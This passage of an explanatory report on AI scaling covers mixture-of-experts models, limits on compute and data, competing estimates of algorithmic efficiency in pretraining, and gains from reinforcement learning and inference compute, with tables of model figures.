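Another way to cut running costs is to use a mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 256 such experts in most layers. The router picks eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for each token. The total determines how much memory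 the model needs, while the compute per token, in training and in use, depends on the active number.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 6.3 × 10²³ |
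| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 46 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

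Parameter counts have become a poor guide to capability. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size. DeepSeek-V3 is larger than Llama 3.1 by total parameters but has only a tenth as many active. It used less than a tenth of the training compute, yet matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Neither the total nor the active count reflects the quality of the data or the post-training.

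The largest models grew again in 2026. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. That is 20 times as many as Grok 4.20 has. New hardware has made models of this size practical, since a single Blackwell rack can hold 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each with some memory to spare.

For the closed models of 2026, even the number of active parameters is a guess. If a run used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and followed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND gives 3.3 trillion active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models seem to do best with more tokens per active parameter. At 120 tokens per active parameter, the same compute gives 1.3 trillion active parameters, and if one parameter in eight is active, the total is about 10 trillion.

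### Longer runs and more text

Training runs can't keep getting longer. To get the best possible model by a certain date, a developer can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, a run of *T* years yields effective compute proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. With performance per dollar rising by 1.35 times a year and algorithmic efficiency by 3, *g* is ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, so the best run length is about 8.6 months.

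Epoch AI, which uses these rates, puts the limit at 6 to 14 months (90% interval). In its data on 38 large language models since 2020, training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would then grow by 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6 times a year. If methods improved by 6 times a year instead of 3, the best length would be under six months.

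Developers may have already stopped lengthening their training runs. According to alby13, Musk's 10-trillion-parameter model needs only about two months of pretraining. This is only one company's plan, but if others are doing the same, growth in training compute already has to come from more chips rather than longer runs.

Data could also become scarce. If parameters and tokens grow equally, fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as many tokens each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The hypothetical run with 1.3 trillion active parameters would use about 160 trillion. Developers can repeat text a few times, generate new text or build larger models than the scaling law recommends, so a shortage would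 probably make compute less effective before it stopped anyone from using more.

### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

The supply of chips may set a tighter limit. The leading laboratories' use of compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which can continue only while other users hold enough for the laboratories to take over. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of these laboratories were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column gives each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation.

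| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The figures for OpenAI are the firmest because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After accounting for better chips, its computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's share of it rose from about 7% to 11%.

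Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. All five laboratories together could sustain such growth for less time. They had 38% at the end of 2025, and would need all of the world's AI compute by mid-2028 if they quadrupled theirs each year while the total grew 2.7-fold. Their growth would have to slow before then, because smaller AI companies, operators of recommender systems and many other users also want chips.

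Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The article puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x per year.

Some of that increase reflects higher prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Anthropic's accounts, reports that the quarter's bill included $5 billion in short-term commitments, at much higher prices than multi-year contracts. Compute spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48% the previous quarter. A company that pays extra for short-term capacity is probably struggling to get enough, as one would expect if the room for growth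 were already shrinking.

Borrowing has been easier. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion, and for which lenders put up nearly $50 billion. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, and most of that part pays 5.75% interest. A further $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not back and which is last in line for repayment, pays 8.5%. So investors will lend against a laboratory's promise alone, but at a higher interest rate. Broadcom, which backs most of the chip loans, also depends on AI demand, so a slump would hurt both it and Anthropic.

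Once the laboratories have taken over all the chips they can from other users, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For that total to keep growing fourfold a year while performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending on compute would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year. Starting from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

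The laboratories would have one way left to keep their largest training runs growing at the present rate. They could give those runs a bigger share of their compute, leaving less for customers or for the search for better methods. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Shifting compute in this way would work only for a while. After that, if chip sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, training compute would double about every nine months instead of every five.

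## Efficiency gains in pretraining

When chips are scarce, a developer can still build a better model by using compute more efficiently. Outsiders can't observe how much efficiency improves each year, so they infer it from the compute that different models needed to perform equally well. If a 2021 method needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss on a fixed text and a 2023 method needs only 10²¹, efficiency has improved tenfold in two years.

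Real models are rarely so easy to compare, because they differ in size and training data and seldom reach the same loss. Epoch AI describes two ways around this. One is to pick a level of performance, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and draw a line through those models. This takes few assumptions but leaves only a handful of models per line. The other is to fit a formula relating performance to compute and date, which uses all the data but gives misleading results if the formula is wrong. Researchers can also retrain old and new methods side by side, at whatever scale their compute budget allows.

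### The eight-month estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, fits a formula to data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The team gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For each model, they had the date, size, amount of training data and perplexity on standard texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English.

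They then took the usual scaling law and let both of its penalties shrink over time:

L = (A/Nᵃ) × e^(−*pt*) + (B/Dᵇ) × e^(−*qt*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date. The rate *p* describes how quickly better methods reduce the loss from having too few parameters, and *q* describes how quickly they reduce the loss from having too little text. The team left out the floor, E, because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

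A model with N parameters in year *t* has the same size penalty as a model from the reference year with N × e^(*pt*/*a*) parameters. This effective number of parameters therefore doubles every (*a*/*p*) × ln 2 years, and effective data doubles every (*b*/*q*) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so their growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

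Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. They tried about 90 versions of their formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Using updated data, Epoch AI now gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the efficiency gain in the same study.

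Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain. The data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enough compute to provide one.

The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Ho has since conceded in a piece for Epoch AI that this is clearly false, and mentions a calculation that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Bigger budgets and better methods arrived together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Gains from better training text would also appear in this analysis as gains from better algorithms.

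### The missing inventions

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training methods. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested the functions that process each unit's output, the method for representing word order, the steps that keep the network's numbers in a workable range, the learning-rate schedule, and the rule for adjusting parameters.

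Most of these changes saved less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. The team also took rough gains from other people's work for mixtures of experts (a factor of 2), better datasets (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6). Multiplying these three gains by the 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

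Their proposed answer is that the tests were too small to reveal the largest gains, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. In the curves they fitted to the two designs, with C as training compute in FLOP, the loss above a floor of 1.9 was

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To find its gain, give an LSTM some amount of compute C and ask how much a transformer needs to reach the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal and solving gives

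gain = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Compute a transformer needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.4 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute raises the gain 3.6-fold. If the exponents were equal, C would drop out of the formula and the gain would be the same in every row. When the team compared their modern transformer with one built from older components, the exponents were nearly equal, at 0.093 and 0.089, so the later refinements shifted the curve but hardly changed its slope.

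Correcting Kaplan's scaling advice also became more valuable with size, because the old advice wasted little compute on a small model and much more on a large one. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team uses as the budget of a notable model in 2023, they estimate a 3.7-fold gain from the correction, 352-fold from the move to the transformer and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two changes that depend on model size account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data might explain some of the difference.

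The total is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930, about double the later figure, in the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could be from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs have also had far less tuning at large sizes than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The share due to scale is more certain, because the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the exponents.

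Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means if compute stops growing. In an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets grew, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from adopting the transformer, which a developer can do only once.

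The efficiency gain from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale. Forethought cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain grew with compute.

### Progress since the transformer

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tried to estimate the total efficiency gain since 2018 from everything except the transformer and the corrected scaling law. Byrnes, who reports no experience training language models, estimates a factor of 2 to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five other published refinements, and, as a guess, 2 for tricks that the published tests left out. The combined gain is probably less than a factor of 10, or around 30% a year. This excludes methods for handling long texts, which Byrnes considers very important but can't quantify.

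Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. That rate would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years, and Byrnes suspects that the estimate double-counts some gains. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the links between them become congested, and utilisation drops to 40%. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, they have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included it. Such gains are also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

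But Amodei may have meant that the rate is 4 now and used to be lower. He can also see internal methods that Byrnes can't. The objection is stronger against carelessly multiplying a company's figure by hardware growth than against the figure itself.

According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. In January 2026, Karpathy's public project, nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

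Byrnes splits the 600-fold gain into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning methods, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. The split is a guess made to fit the total, but the hardware figure comes from a measured trend of about 30% a year. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much recipes and data contributed to efficiency gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public dataset. They then trained models using old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

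The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the datasets included UltraFineWeb, which was drawn from a much larger part of the web. Its makers trained a program to pick out text that improves a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on any one text would favour models trained on similar text.

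At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better training recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two effects were largely independent, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Their gains therefore roughly multiply, for a combined factor of 44 over the six years. This is equivalent to a gain of 1.9 times a year, with 1.5 times from data and 1.24 times from recipes.

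This agrees well with nanochat, which also started from GPT-2, used carefully chosen educational text and tested models on questions. The factor of 3.7 is also close to Byrnes's guess of 5 for learning methods. It is consistent with the much larger gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the largest models, because Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the biggest of these runs. A small model can store little of its training text, so it benefits greatly from careful selection. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on all of it dozens of times. Forethought cites research in which the advantage of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that holds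 generally, the factor of 12 overstates the gain from data selection for leading models.

Better recipes, by contrast, probably matter more as runs get larger. Patel and Han point out that much work on model design keeps very large runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP has none of those problems. They also did not test synthetic data, which the leading developers use widely. So although data was the main source of improvement for small public models, it is unclear whether the same is true at the frontier.

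### Catching up with a known capability

Estimated rates are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, examined models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed to reach it, and fitted a line to them.

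The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-supported lines falls nearly 60-fold. Individual lines fall between 2-fold and about 30,000-fold a year. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. In reasoning mode, the newer model outperformed the older one with around a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But when Scher compared the base models, their capabilities were very close, and the clear lead came with post-training and reasoning. The rate also excludes the extra inference compute used for reasoning.

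Starting from an inefficient model makes efficiency gains look faster than they are. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, after an enormous training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. Removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which one critic thought were responsible for the whole result, left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44.

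Unlike the leader, followers also know that the goal is attainable, often know roughly how to reach it, and can train on text written by the model they are chasing. Scher includes these advantages because they reduce the compute a follower needs, but they don't help the leader advance. Newer models have also had more training aimed at the kinds of tests in the index, which exaggerates the trend.

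The critic still agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate for catching up. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold in the year after its release in September 2025, and the critic predicted a fall of nearly 13-fold.

### One company's recipe

In September 2026, Magic, a small company that builds coding models, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the pretraining compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of the leading Chinese open models. Magic's run used around half as many FLOP as GPT-3's training run and cost roughly $500,000.

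Magic compared the models' loss per byte of text, because losses per token aren't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. It tested them on private code, recent little-cited research papers, and worked solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Magic fitted a scaling curve to its own models to estimate how much compute they would need to match each competitor's loss.

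| Competitor | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving on private code | Saving on research papers | Saving on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 times | 24 times | 72 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 48 times | 45 times | 127 times |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 31 times | 41 times | 58 times |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 47 times | 35 times | 15 times |

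Magic's saving depends heavily on the type of text. Compared with Nemotron, Nvidia's open model, the saving is three times as large on code as on mathematics. Magic wants to automate programming and AI research, and gives low priority to subjects such as sport and local news. Some of its advantage therefore comes from focusing its compute on the subjects it prioritizes, while the other developers trained general-purpose models.

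Magic's loss may fall faster with compute than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's Pro model had nearly four times Flash's compute, and Magic's advantage over Pro is larger than its advantage over Flash on all three kinds of text. But two models are weak evidence, and Pro may just be a less efficient run.

Magic also calculates that its recipe is 505 times as efficient as its late-2024 recipe. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.9 by early 2026, by a further factor of 11 by July, and by a further factor of 24 by September. But the 2024 recipe was a poor starting point, since Nemotron, the best open model in Magic's comparison, was already 24 times as efficient by the same measure. Magic's new recipe is therefore only about 21 times as efficient as Nemotron.

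That is still far more than expected at a rate of 3 times a year, and it came from tens of changes to the network, the training procedure and the data. Magic tests each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change only if the fitted curve suggests that it will help at large scale. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading laboratories have recipes this good, because their base models are secret.

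### The NanoGPT speedrun

The fastest publicly recorded improvement comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a fixed loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, in the shortest possible time on eight H100s (METR, 2026). *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis by a member of Gundlach's team, gives the target loss as 3.28 and the maximum model size as 124 million active parameters. METR, which evaluates AI systems, counts four recent contributions credited to AI agents as of April 2026.

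| Date | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds |
| October 2026, new record | 6.7 seconds |

The early times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the May record is from *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a blog post by a group of Yale students. The last record is from Brunborg (2026), *N-gram hinted language modeling*. The total improvement is about 400-fold in roughly two and a half years, or 11-fold per year. Without Brunborg's entry, it is 68-fold, or a little over 5-fold per year.

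Brunborg gave the model hints retrieved from a store of n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This cut training time sixfold, more than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The hints may do little for a large model, which probably learns most common phrases anyway. The contest can't test this because every entrant works at the same tiny scale.

The contest also rewards many changes that don't reduce the FLOP needed for learning. Brunborg's list of earlier records includes faster communication between chips and an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, the software the program runs on. The upgrade took 4 seconds off a record of 178 seconds. These changes save time and money on the same hardware, but a count of FLOP would miss them. Anyone who counts them as efficiency gains and also counts a company's improved utilisation as extra compute will count them twice.

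Magic uses the speedrun to test ideas quickly, but has found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve large ones. It also found that it could remove some features common to most language models without harming performance at large scale.

### Choosing a rate

The estimates differ mainly because they hold different things fixed.

| Estimate | What the models must match | What counts as a gain | Period | Gain per year |
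|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | Methods and data, as budgets grew | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text | A list of known changes, at each year's budget | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Scores on easy questions | Public recipes and data, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| Scher | Scores on an index of benchmarks | Anything that helps a follower, including post-training | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
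| Magic | Loss on private code and papers | One company's progress from a weak start | Late 2024–September 2026 | About 30 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of 3.28 on web text | Time on eight H100s | Early 2024–October 2026 | About 11 times |

The first two rows are the right ones to use for past growth in effective compute at the frontier, because they follow budgets as they grew. For a forecast in which training runs stop growing, the 13-month doubling time at fixed compute is a better starting point, though it is probably optimistic unless somebody finds another change as valuable as the transformer. Magic's results are a reason not to rule out such a change.

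Neither row includes post-training. Epoch AI guesses that the full rate, with post-training, is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

A regulator who wants to know how long a threshold will remain useful needs the catch-up rate instead. If a capability first required 10²⁶ FLOP and the requirement falls 2.7-fold a year, a developer will still need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ after two years, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. If it falls 16-fold a year, the developer will need only 4 × 10²³ after two years, and the requirement will have dropped below the threshold before the end of the first year.

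## Post-training, reasoning and the cost of running models

Efficiency gains in pretraining make it cheaper to reach a given loss. Since late 2024, models have also become much more capable with hardly any change in loss. Developers achieved this by using reinforcement learning to train base models to work through problems at length, and by giving the models more computing time for each question.

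### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

A checkable problem is one whose answer a program can mark, such as an equation with a known solution or a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests. Training repeats the same cycle over a large collection of such problems:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, each with its working and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
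2. A program marks each attempt, for instance 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training software compares each mark with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

In a common method called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

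If two attempts out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

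Habits that tend to precede right answers, such as checking a result or giving up on a bad approach, become more common because attempts that contain them score better, so nobody has to mark the written working, or chain of thought, itself. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the company trained its "o-series" of reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. These models also use tools while they reason, for example to run a short program or crop an image. AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that OpenAI began this training around 2023 or 2024, combining automatically marked problems with further training on high-quality data. The first result was o1-preview, followed by o1.

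An older method, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. The critic generally helped when each adjustment drew on few attempts or compute was limited. With a large budget, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute. GRPO needed more attempts to catch up on longer and more complex tasks.

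Long attempts make reinforcement learning inefficient because a right-or-wrong mark provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that a model learns less than one bit per 10,000 tokens from long chains of reasoning. A billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each would total 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds as many as in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but their marks would hold at most 125 megabytes of information. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token.

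By this measure, reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently, but the few bits it provides are about whether the model succeeds, which is what the developer wants to know. Those bits may be enough if the base model already has most of the necessary skills and only has to learn when to use them.

### Turning computing time into better answers

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token. If a question needs more, the model has to spread the work over many tokens, writing intermediate results that become part of the input for later steps. Writing more steps also gives it more chances to detect a mistake.

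Another way to use extra compute is to make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer is 65% in ten attempts and 99.5% in fifty. Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out a correct one, as tests can for code. Without a checker, one can take the most common answer, but that fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

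Many published results show roughly log-linear returns to inference compute, according to METR (2026). Each time the compute is multiplied by a given factor, the score rises by about the same number of points. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, raising a score from 50 to 80 takes 1,000 times as much. Small improvements from extra inference are therefore cheap, but large ones soon become unaffordable unless training also makes the model better at using the compute.

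For o3, OpenAI used about ten times more compute than before for reinforcement learning and ten times more for reasoning at inference, and performance was still rising.

### The gain at equal pretraining loss

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Comparing two models with the same loss but different capability therefore gives a rough estimate of how much the later training stages add. The table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. It labels the capability scores AECI, a variant of the ECI.

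| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though the two models have almost the same loss. Ivanov quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the ECI frontier rises 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

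GPT-4.5 shows what better pretraining achieved without this step. OpenAI scaled up its pretraining by about another factor of ten, according to the Oxford Martin article. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress at the average rate Cotra and Denain give for OpenAI's models from 2022 through 2025. Yet it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

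The 22 points reflect both o3's training and its use of far more compute per question. These effects are hard to separate because o3 learned to use that compute through reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

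The gain may also be smaller outside mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluding that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. He bases this on OpenAI's loss series, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. His conclusion probably understates progress in pretraining, because GPT-4o seems to have reached the same loss as GPT-4 with about a ninth as many parameters. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 but before GPT-4o and o3, which may distort comparisons between GPT-4 and the later models.

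### Gains that continue after the first jump

A developer can switch from ordinary models to reasoning models only once, so the jump from GPT-4o to o3 is weak evidence about later progress. Ivanov's study is more useful because it includes only reasoning models. It covers 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov included every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the study's machine.

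Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all of it newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for their different ways of splitting text. The next step was to fit

ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Here *c* is the yearly gain for models with the same loss, estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). The yearly gain at the same loss was therefore 52% of the best open-weight models' yearly improvement (95% interval 35% to 75%).

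The result hardly depended on the kind of text. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's loss series, which uses only code, might exaggerate progress if newer models train on more code. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the estimate more, but 52% always stayed within the error bars.

If the result carried over to the leading closed models, a rule that stopped developers from lowering their pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that one can assume this, especially because such a rule would lead developers to concentrate entirely on post-training and inference.

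The estimate also rests on only nineteen models, and those from the same developer are not independent. The coefficient *c* includes the effect of everything other than the loss that improved over time, including training aimed at benchmarks and training on the outputs of stronger closed models. Neither would help the leading developers as much. A straight line also can't show whether the gains were shrinking by July 2026. Still, the first jump to reasoning alone can't easily explain even the lower end of the interval, which is about a third of the total pace.

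### Whether reinforcement learning can keep growing

Reinforcement learning could grow very fast at first because it used so little compute. Suppose it takes 1% as much as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase makes it equal to pretraining and raises the total by 82%. A third would multiply the total by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which is fivefold a year at the recent pace and perhaps 2.5-fold if chips become the limit.

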